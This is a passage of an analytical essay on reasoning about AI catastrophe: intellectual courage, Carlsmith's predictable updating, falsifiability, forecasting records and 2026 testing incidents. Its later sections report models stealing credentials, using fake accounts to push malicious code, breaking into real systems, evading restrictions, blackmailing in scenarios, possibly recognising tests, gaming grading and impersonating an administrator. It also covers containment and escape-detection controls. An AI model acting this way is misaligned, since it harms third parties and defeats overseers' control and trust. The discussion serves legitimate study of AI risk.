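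Such guesses lead some people to give up on precise probabilities. Thorstad tells Pierson and Gibert that governments and oil companies planning decades ahead often describe several possible futures and look for policies that would do tolerably well in all of them. This is a sensible way to admit ignorance, but it doesn't always favour doing nothing. A planner who thinks the risk from AI could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten must also consider how each policy would perform if the risk were one in ten. Chappell thinks that refusing to use numbers at all usually means giving the danger no weight. A planner can avoid this by including the bad cases, but it can easily happen if people stop discussing the danger because they can't put a number on it.

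Humility about remedies can matter more than humility about the risk. Thorstad imagines a rich foundation that locks its granary during the Great Depression and tells the hungry people outside that it is saving its resources for future generations, but can't say how it will help those generations. He adds that wealthy Americans at the time might well have spent the money on eugenics. Pierson replies that a foundation that prevented the Second World War would have done enormous good. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to think that anyone deciding how to spend the money in the early 1930s would have foreseen the war and known how to stop it.

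The granary example is a good objection to taking money from proven charities to fund vague projects, even if the risk from AI is high. Chappell can accept this objection, since he rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on existential risk and asks only for a nontrivial share. The example is a much weaker objection to asking a company to test an AI system before releasing it, because the company knows what the test is for and running it doesn't leave anyone hungry.

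## When is taking an unpopular warning seriously courage, and when is it credulity?

People who took AI catastrophe seriously before it was respectable can look brave in hindsight, but so can people who accept a frightening story on weak grounds and stand by it despite ridicule. Telling them apart requires knowing what courage involves beyond holding an unpopular opinion.

### The conditions of intellectual courage

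In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), Baehr says that intellectual courage requires the thinker to believe he faces a threat, but the threat need not be real and he need not feel afraid. A biologist who handles a venomous snake for his research can be courageous even if, unknown to him, a genetic defect has made the snake harmless. Kidd, in *Epistemic Courage and the Harms of Epistemic Life*, is stricter and thinks a virtuously courageous person judges accurately what is dangerous. A man might publish warnings about AI for readers who all agree with him, yet think he is risking his reputation. Baehr could call him courageous, while Kidd would say he has misjudged his situation. Kidd's standard seems better suited to this debate because people can find it flattering to imagine that they are persecuted.

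The thinker must also aim at something like truth or understanding. If the immediate aim is to save lives, Baehr would call the courage moral rather than intellectual, so a campaigner who risks arrest to stop an AI project may be very brave without being intellectually brave. Baehr imagines a reporter who exposes corrupt regimes at great personal risk because he wants a Pulitzer Prize. The reporter is courageous, but his courage isn't an intellectual virtue unless he comes to care about the truth. Outsiders can't see motives directly, but they can watch how someone who warns about AI reacts to evidence that the danger is smaller than he thought.

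Finally, Baehr requires that the risk be worth running and that it be reasonable to think the effort could succeed. One of his examples is a painfully shy student who enrols at a university even though she fears that dealing with strangers will cause a breakdown. Her fear is groundless, but she is still admirable for overcoming it. But if the only university open to her were so bad that she would learn more at home, she would merely be quixotic.

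Studying AI catastrophe meets these conditions more easily than believing in it does. Knowing whether AI threatens humanity would be so valuable that a researcher could reasonably risk her career for a modest chance of finding out. But if she becomes certain of a catastrophe after reading one vivid essay and resigns to warn others, she has been credulous about the argument and rash with her career, however calmly she bears the consequences.

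Courage can also mean giving something up. Baehr's examples include abandoning a line of research that has reached a dead end, even if that means losing funding, and suspending judgement about something that everyone around you believes. It may also take courage to keep in mind good reasons for rejecting your community's view when forgetting them would be easier. *Why Be Courageous?* places the virtue between conformity on one side and rashness or contrarianism on the other, so disagreeing for its own sake isn't courageous.

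### The appeal to Galileo

Defenders of unpopular views often cite Galileo, whom the Inquisition condemned in 1633 for holding that the Earth moves around the Sun. His case shows that authorities can be badly wrong, but not that the people they reject are usually right. Scholars also ridiculed Velikovsky, and his theories were false. Galileo based his confidence on arguments and observations, such as the phases of Venus, which other astronomers could check with their own telescopes.

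Ridicule is usually weak evidence against a claim. Suppose 1% of startling new claims are true, and experts ridicule 90% of the false ones and 50% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, they would ridicule 891 false ones and 5 true ones, so learning that they ridiculed a claim should lower your credence in it from 1% to about 0.6%. Ridicule could support a claim only if experts were more likely to ridicule a true claim than a false one, which is hard to believe of any field that makes progress.

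Whether taking an unpopular warning seriously is courage or credulity depends largely on whether the people laughing at it have looked at the argument. Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He hadn't yet heard the argument for worrying about AI, so his laughter was no evidence that the argument was bad.

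Marshall and Warren, who showed that bacteria cause ulcers, are a more useful precedent than Galileo because Fleisher describes the evidence they had. He suggests, as an illustration, that a reasonable person in about 1980 might have given the bacterial theory a 15% chance of being true and the acid theory 80%. Hardly anyone was working on the bacterial theory, which was a reason to study it but also slight evidence that it was false, since experts tend to neglect bad theories. Marshall and Warren also had a specific reason to think the field had settled the question too early. An influential 1954 study had found no bacteria in the stomach, but it hadn't used the silver stain needed to detect the relevant ones. So they could test the theory with existing methods, and Marshall eventually drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they caused infection.

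People who compare themselves with Marshall should be able to name a particular mistake by the sceptics, like the missing stain, and a way to check it. Those who warn about AI can do this for some of their claims, since researchers can test how existing systems behave. But they have no test like Marshall's drinking the broth for the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

### What believers and doubters have risked

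Kidd lists harms that inquiry can bring, including lost income, ridicule, dismissal, damage to mental health and a loss of trust in one's own judgement. The same act can threaten one person and not another. A respected professor can lose a reputation that a new graduate doesn't have yet, while the graduate may have no secure job to fall back on.

Early advocates of AI risk mostly worked at the margins of academia and published much of their thinking on internet forums. They chiefly risked their standing with colleagues, and some of that risk has persisted. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* reports that reviewers liked a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, but the chair overruled them and rejected it as "too speculative". The paper used evidence from existing machine-learning systems to argue that future ones might pursue goals that people don't want.

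Thorstad's critical paper on power-seeking met the same kind of resistance. He read Pierson and Gibert part of a rejection in which the editor complained that the arguments he was criticising ranged from "silly napkin math" to "speculative metaphysics" to formal studies of learning agents, and that little of this was philosophy of science. An editor can reasonably decide that a subject belongs in another journal, but if philosophers send these arguments to computer scientists, and computer scientists find them too speculative, nobody examines them properly.

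Thorstad largely shares the editor's low opinion of the subject, so he isn't a straightforward victim of closed-mindedness. His colleagues thank him for arguing that robots won't kill everyone, but they consider this too easy to count as research. He expects people judging his tenure case to worry that he has speculated too much. He put his career at some risk by examining arguments whose conclusion he considers very unlikely.

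He also faced pressure from the other direction. When he worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, in a building full of effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, many of whom worry about AI), he says he got "a lot of flack from management" for refusing to answer forum posts. Yet the institute had hired him, and his critical paper was paid for by a funder whose decisions he says Yudkowsky can influence. His experience is therefore poor evidence that these communities punish doubters, though someone with less standing might find it harder to disagree.

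After the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it no longer took much courage for an AI researcher to express concern. It could still take some in a philosophy department. In an organisation that exists to prevent AI catastrophe, the person who needs courage is more likely to be the employee who has begun to think the danger is small, because her job and many of her friendships may depend on the shared concern. She is no more likely to be right for being outnumbered there than the early advocates were for being outnumbered everywhere else. (Group pressure can also shape what people believe in the first place, which is a separate problem.)

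Fleisher's point about neglected theories can likewise support either side, depending on which one is neglected. When almost nobody was studying AI catastrophe, a newcomer could add a lot by taking it up. In communities where most people now accept the danger, a newcomer may add more by looking for flaws in the case for it, as Thorstad did.

### Accepting an argument without feeling alarmed

Even people who publicly accept the argument may not feel that it describes the real world. In the essay *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls that after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and starting to work on the subject, he thought the case was strong but wasn't frightened. He could picture cities burnt in a nuclear war but not how AI would kill him, and when he asked someone at the office, the answer was "whirling knives". He met many others who were convinced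 intellectually but whose guts, as he puts it, still expected life to go on as normal.

At first he took this as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical. He has since come to give gut scepticism less weight, partly because people often fail to feel dangers they know about. Young men who went to war expecting unpleasant trenches and dead friends were still unprepared for them. Everyone knows they will die, yet a diagnosis can come as a shock, and not fearing death isn't evidence that a person is immortal.

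He also noticed that his feelings about AI did not reflect what he already knew until he saw the results. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but the newest ones still startled him when he tried them. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, without ever imagining talking to a much cleverer version. Then researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party, and the paper made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. A year earlier he would have said that such an experiment was very likely to happen.

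### When you can predict that you will change your mind

Carlsmith's remedy is a rule of probability. Your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each of them. For a piece of evidence E that will either appear or not:

credence now = P(E) × credence if E appears + P(not E) × credence if it doesn't

You can reasonably expect to become more worried about AI catastrophe without raising your credence now. Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a credence of 10%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that engineers will build extremely powerful AI in the next 20 years, which would raise her credence to 12%, and a 20% chance that they won't, which would lower it to 2%. Her current credence is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. She will probably become more worried, but if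 she moved to 12% now, she would be ignoring the smaller chance of a larger fall.

Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile on, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. When no sign appears, your risk rises to 10%, even though you will probably survive. Carlsmith thinks that people who believe something is false should usually expect to become more confident of that over time, so a sceptic who keeps getting more worried should wonder why. The boat is an exception, because you learn that there is a waterfall before you learn how big it is. AI may be another if people find out that powerful systems are coming before they can tell whether those systems are safe.

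The rule still limits how much more worried you can expect to become. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". From a distance, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. Then the model arrives, it is as clever as she expected, and she finds herself at 50%. If that is a reasonable reaction, she should have used 50% in her original calculation and started at 42%. She could also have lost money by her mistake. Before the model came out, she might have agreed that if it was scary smart she would sell, for $30, a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe. She expected the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then, but it is worth $50. (Nobody could collect on this bet, so it only illustrates the inconsistency.)

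Carlsmith found this error in his own report. His original estimate of 5%, combined with his 65% chance that the systems would exist by 2070, implied a risk of only about 8% if people built them. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

It follows from the rule that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold. Suppose your credence is p, and you think there is a chance q that it will one day be x times as high. That possibility alone contributes q × xp to the average, which can't exceed p, so q can't exceed 1/x.

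Holding a very low estimate therefore requires confidence that one will never come to see the risk as far higher. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad once put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in five million, and later called even that figure too generous, while doubting that such estimates make much sense. Someone who accepts the one in five million figure must think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever drop to 99%.

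The rule also undermines waiting until a warning becomes respectable before taking it seriously. Suppose a man says he will put the risk at 1% if a leading scientific journal publishes the argument, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that one will. His estimate today should then be at least 0.1%. If he calls the idea absurd in the meantime, he may be following his colleagues rather than his own assessment of the evidence.

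People's off-the-cuff probabilities are too imprecise for the rule to be applied very strictly. Someone asked for the probability that a potato will be the next president might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, and it would be silly to accuse them of a ten-billion-fold error. Carlsmith also warns against sticking to a bad estimate to look consistent. He allows that when he raised his own 5% estimate, he may have had too little new evidence to justify the change and may simply have been wrong before. He suspects that people fail to admit such mistakes more out of embarrassment and group loyalty than out of respect for their old calculations, so he asks others not to mock those who change their minds.

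### Objections to overruling the gut

Carlsmith accepts that when an argument feels wrong, the feeling may rest on information a person can't put into words. He says that people who urge you to ignore your gut may be trying, deliberately or not, to get past an important defence. Alexander resists brilliant theories of ancient history for a similar reason.

A feeling that a warning is wrong is evidence against it only if you would be less likely to have that feeling if the danger were real. Most people have never experienced anything like an AI catastrophe, so they would feel that life will go on as normal whether or not one was about to happen. Their feeling therefore shows very little. An engineer who has trained many AI systems, and who has a nagging sense that they don't behave like determined planners, may have noticed something that the written arguments leave out. She should try to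 work out what she has noticed before she overrules that sense.

Alarm can be misleading as well. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate in advance. Perhaps people who meet an impressive new AI system overreact in the same way. Carlsmith calls this a matter of judgement. He tends to trust his future self, who will know more, and he would do so equally if that self turned out to be less afraid.

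*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* argues that Carlsmith has misdiagnosed his mistake, and that he mainly failed to imagine the future in enough detail. The essay therefore recommends telling concrete stories, and offers one in which AI-run companies gradually take over the economy until people have no control of it, without any single system seizing power. Such stories can reveal gaps in an argument, because the writer has to explain how each stage leads to the next. But they also encourage the conjunction fallacy, so a person who reads many of them may go from too little alarm to too much.

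Making a danger feel real can also do personal harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student describes the six months after both the certainty of death and the risk from AI began to feel real. The student became depressed, lost the motivation to work, put off exams, thought less clearly and cared less about helping others than about staying alive. The student also examined the arguments more closely and ended up with slightly better views about AI safety, but didn't think this benefit outweighed the harm. This is one person's experience, and the student mentions a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time. Carlsmith, who had included a short warning about mental health in his essay, replied that people should consider how to handle such feelings in practice as well as what to believe.

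Imagining something terrible can take courage, but by Baehr's standard the student wasn't a coward for deciding to stop, because the harm was severe and the gain in understanding was small. Carlsmith's rule doesn't require anyone to be frightened either. A person can ask what she would believe if the next generation of AI turned out as capable as she expects, write down that estimate, and compare it with her present one.

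## Can the arguments be tested, and what has the record shown so far?

Critics of the argument for AI catastrophe often call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complains that believers mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!", calls their position "a conspiracy theory about math and code", and questions their motives.

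Andreessen is right that this is a bad answer. But he opens his essay with an untested claim of his own, that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If that is a prediction about how AI systems will behave, some observations would count against it and support the people he is criticising. Nobody could observe the catastrophe itself in time, but the argument for catastrophe may also lead people to expect things they can check sooner.

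### When good behaviour proves little

In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher raised a subtler version of the complaint in response to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that an AI with dangerous goals might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being changed or shut down, and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. It might also hide some of its abilities from testers.

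Danaher compares this argument with sceptical theism, a reply to the argument that a good God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists say that human minds are too limited to grasp God's reasons, so our failure to find a reason for some suffering is no evidence that there isn't one. Their critics answer that if God may have hidden reasons for anything, God may have hidden reasons to deceive us, and believers then lose their grounds for trusting much else.

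People who accept Bostrom's point may similarly lose the ordinary way of learning whether a machine is trustworthy, which is to watch what it does. Danaher thinks this could be taken to reduce the doomsayers' position to absurdity, or as another reason to join them, since nobody could then be confident that an advanced AI was safe. He notes the damage is narrower than in the religious case, because it affects only what people infer about AI. He also wants writers to be clearer about how likely a hidden danger has to be before it matters.

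The comparison with sceptical theism is exact only if a dangerous AI would be as likely to pass a test as a safe one. Suppose you think a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe system would pass a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time. Your credence that the system is dangerous should fall to about 17% if it passes and rise to 50% if it fails, so passing is weak evidence of safety. By the same rule that Carlsmith applied to predictable worry, anyone who would become more worried when an AI misbehaves must become at least slightly less worried when it doesn't.

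Unless progress is very sudden, we should also expect developers to build systems that hide their bad tendencies poorly before they build any that hide them well. If developers had spent years making AI more capable and independent without seeing such behaviour, believers would have had to explain why.

### Regression to the inscrutable

In his interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad describes a "regression to the inscrutable" among effective altruists, who he says place more and more confidence in the risks that science can least examine. He thinks they moved on to future AI and biotechnology as fears about asteroids and nuclear war faded. He compares them to the boy who cried wolf, and asks where the earlier catastrophes were.

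Pierson replied that worry would naturally end up where evidence is thin, since good evidence has removed it elsewhere. A person could reason this way and still think the total risk was tiny. Thorstad accepted this but sees no independent reason to believe the total is large.

Gibert compared the problem to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes the book contains a mistake. If she knows that exactly one of 50 sentences is false, finding that 49 are true should make her suspect the last one. But if she doesn't know that any are false, the same finding is a reason to trust the last one. Thorstad thinks extinction this century is like the book with no known mistake. There is good evidence that humanity will end some day, but not that the cause is on anyone's list of ten current dangers.

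How much ruling out some dangers should raise the probability of the others depends on the starting estimate. Suppose there are ten equally likely dangers, at most one of which will strike. Someone who starts with a 5% chance that one of them will, and then rules out nine, should put the tenth at about 0.5%, roughly where it was before. Someone who starts with a 90% chance should raise the tenth from 9% to 47%.

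Thorstad's objection works against anyone who settled on AI as a threat by ruling out other dangers, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, who gives reasons to expect trouble from AI in particular. AI has also become less inscrutable, because researchers can now study systems that make plans, use computers and sometimes disobey instructions.

### What would count against each premise

Believers can make their case easier to test by splitting it into separate claims. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They claim that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. They also say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human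 were still two decades away, so its absence in 2045 would count against them.

Carlsmith's premises give a fuller answer to Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the systems is possible and affordable | AI outperforms experts at research or strategy and carries out long plans | Progress stalls for years despite heavy spending |
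| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Companies deploy agents that have known faults | Companies hold powerful systems back for long periods |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Faults return in new forms after developers fix them | Fixes last as systems improve, even when systems can't recognise a test |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Systems take access nobody gave them, and do growing damage | Systems that could take more power regularly leave it alone |
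| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | People repeatedly fail to stop smaller episodes | People catch and stop such episodes quickly |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | None, because this is a value judgement | None |

Evidence on the fifth premise is indirect, since stopping a weak system shows little about stopping a strong one.

### A forecasting tournament

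The most careful record of predictions concerns the pace of AI progress, which bears on the first premise. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022 with experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with records of accurate short-range prediction. The 169 participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

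By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
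| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much credit the experts deserve depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The smaller figure is probably nearer the truth, because all four results depended on the same general improvement in AI.

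Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median expert expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

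Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the experts' worry by saying that superforecasters have better judgement about AI, but the experts haven't earned much trust about extinction either. Suppose a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% assumed a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would ever arrive, and she now considers its arrival certain. Her estimate should double to 0.76%, which is still about a quarter of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement would remain because it concerns what such systems would do.

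More answers will arrive in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. (In a separate project, the institute asked worried and sceptical forecasters to look together for questions that would divide them.)

### What AI systems did in 2026

Evidence on the third and fourth premises has to come from behaviour. In experiments with invented scenarios, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already found leading AI models taking harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. The researchers wanted to replace abstract threats with failures that developers could measure. Critics could reply that an invented scenario shows little about real behaviour. In 2026 some of the tests affected real people.

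In a test exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

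Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases. A testing partner's mistake had connected Claude models to the open internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives details of some of them. One model's code stole credentials from a security company that automatically installed software packages to check them for malware. After failing to reach its fictional target, another model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. But during part of the test, the same model noted that it was in an account "with no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge" and stopped its attack.

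The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 records of tests and missed one of the four. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring evidence that such incidents are rare, although the company used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. The very high rate of nine runs out of 43 came from asking a model to hack, with its safeguards off and the internet available.

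Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some later cases, outside hacking exercises, in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In most of these cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

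These incidents are fairly strong evidence for part of the third premise, because a company with plenty of money, skilled staff and a stated concern for safety still could not make its models reliably stay within limits. The incidents are weaker evidence that making safe systems is *much* harder than making attractive unsafe ones, because many of the faults may be easy to fix.

They support the fourth premise only weakly. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and Axios points out that the models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tasks rather than pursuing independent goals. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human. He also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They made an account whose name matched an administrator's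 except for a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e".

However, the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on an AI resenting people or wanting freedom. One of its premises is that access and resources are useful for almost any task, and the models that took credentials to complete an exercise behaved as we would expect if that were true. Their behaviour gives little support to the much stronger claim that capable systems will pursue power until they have disempowered everyone, and the model that stopped its attack is slight evidence against that claim.

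Some of the evidence also counts against the third premise. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail in tests to online writing that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and that newer models no longer behave this way. If training can remove such a tendency and the change lasts, safety is easier to achieve than many people feared.

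But a model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. This disagreement is a practical example of Danaher's problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use could help, but only if researchers monitor ordinary use well.

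### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models acting against what people intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or good training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

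If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a year without disaster is little evidence about more capable systems, and models are becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Together, the two reviews strengthen the case for the first premise and weaken one common reason for doubting the fifth, that nothing terrible has happened so far.

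In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2025), says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, but his worry depends on his reasons for expecting future systems to differ, and the behaviour of present systems can't confirm those reasons.

Companies' responses bear on the second and fifth premises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic's *Improving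 our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

The company stopped its most valuable work for eleven days, so it does not always put speed first. This is evidence against the bleakest view of the incentives, but only modest evidence, because the company soon resumed. The new controls also show that people can respond to a warning before a disaster, which counts against the fifth premise. But a quick halt helps only if somebody notices the problem, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months without disclosing it.

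In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra also argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Training may only teach a model to do well on the tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. People who ask for falsifiable hypotheses from those who believe the arguments for AI catastrophe should also ask for them from companies that say their products are safe.

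### Nanotechnology and other misses

A fair record includes alarms about catastrophes that didn't happen. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky and others, following the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought the only way to avoid this was to build superhuman AI first, so he founded the institute that became MIRI. He later decided that superhuman AI would itself kill everyone. Thorstad sees this history as a series of confident and changing predictions of doom, none of which has come true.

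The nanotechnology case is good evidence that people in this circle can be badly wrong about which technology is coming. It is weaker evidence about what happens once a dangerous technology exists, because nobody built the nanobots. Changing one's mind about AI isn't a fault in itself, and it would have been worse to keep building something one had come to think lethal. But someone who has twice been sure of doom, for different reasons, should expect listeners to discount his confidence.

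Pierson also credited effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19 and about AI long before most people took it seriously. Thorstad answered that they should be judged on what they actually predicted. They had warned of pandemics and AI that could end humanity, and lesser harms don't confirm that prediction. He added that when he asked for a detailed argument that a pandemic could do this, people told him it would be dangerous to share one. They may have been sincere, but outsiders can't give credit to an argument they haven't been shown.

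Thorstad's rule is a sound guard against taking credit for the wrong prediction, but a lesser harm can still be some evidence for a greater one. Suppose a woman gives extinction from AI a 2% chance, and thinks incidents like those of 2026 were 90% likely if that prediction is true and 60% likely if it is false. The incidents should raise her estimate only to about 3%. If she had thought they were 20% likely if the prediction is false, they should raise it to about 8%. COVID-19 was little evidence for an extinction-level pandemic, because ordinary pandemics happen anyway. The AI incidents should trouble someone who expected AI to remain under control "like any other technology" more than someone who always expected it to be unruly but manageable.

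### Christiano's three years

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that models are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

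Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also think AI will transform society, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to become more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend only on getting each AI system to behave safely.

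The incidents of 2026 fit the mechanism Christiano describes. A model that gets round a restriction to finish its task is behaving as one would expect if training had rewarded finishing. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the three-year deadline, which also requires AI to become capable enough to take over and people to fail to stop it.

Kapoor and colleagues have good reason to expect ordinary uses of AI to spread slowly, since a hospital or a ministry takes time to reorganise its work around a new tool. It is less clear that the same delays would protect people from a hostile system, which could try to break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital had adopted AI. Such a system would still need electricity, hardware and some way to act in the physical world. Those are real obstacles, but the slow adoption of office software doesn't show how large they are. Some of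 the 2026 incidents took months to come to light, which suggests that institutions can be slow to protect people as well as slow to adopt AI. That fits Kapoor and colleagues' call for reform, but it also makes relying on institutions as they are riskier.

Christiano's forecast is much easier to test than one about 2070. Suppose that by "high risk" he means 50%, and that a sceptic would say 1%. Three years without a takeover would be about twice as likely on the sceptic's view as on his. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give Christiano's about a one in three chance of being right. That wouldn't refute him, but he and the people who agree with him should then lower their estimate or give a good reason not to.

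### Right or wrong by luck

A bad reasoner can be right and a good one wrong, as Sosa's comparison of beliefs to an archer's shots implies. A superforecaster who studied earlier progress and gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 may have reasoned well and been unlucky, since events with that probability happen about once in 43 times. Several surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by luck, so people can learn more from the tournament as a whole than from the olympiad result alone.

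We can't score forecasts of AI catastrophe over many cases, so luck can decide who looks right. If the best estimate anyone could make today is 10%, there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, in which case a person who said 0.001% will look wiser than one who said 10%. Yet that outcome would favour the lower estimate by only about 10 to 9. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 10,000 to 1, but there might be no survivors to learn from it. And if a warning led engineers to find and repair a fatal fault, the person who gave it might be remembered as an alarmist.

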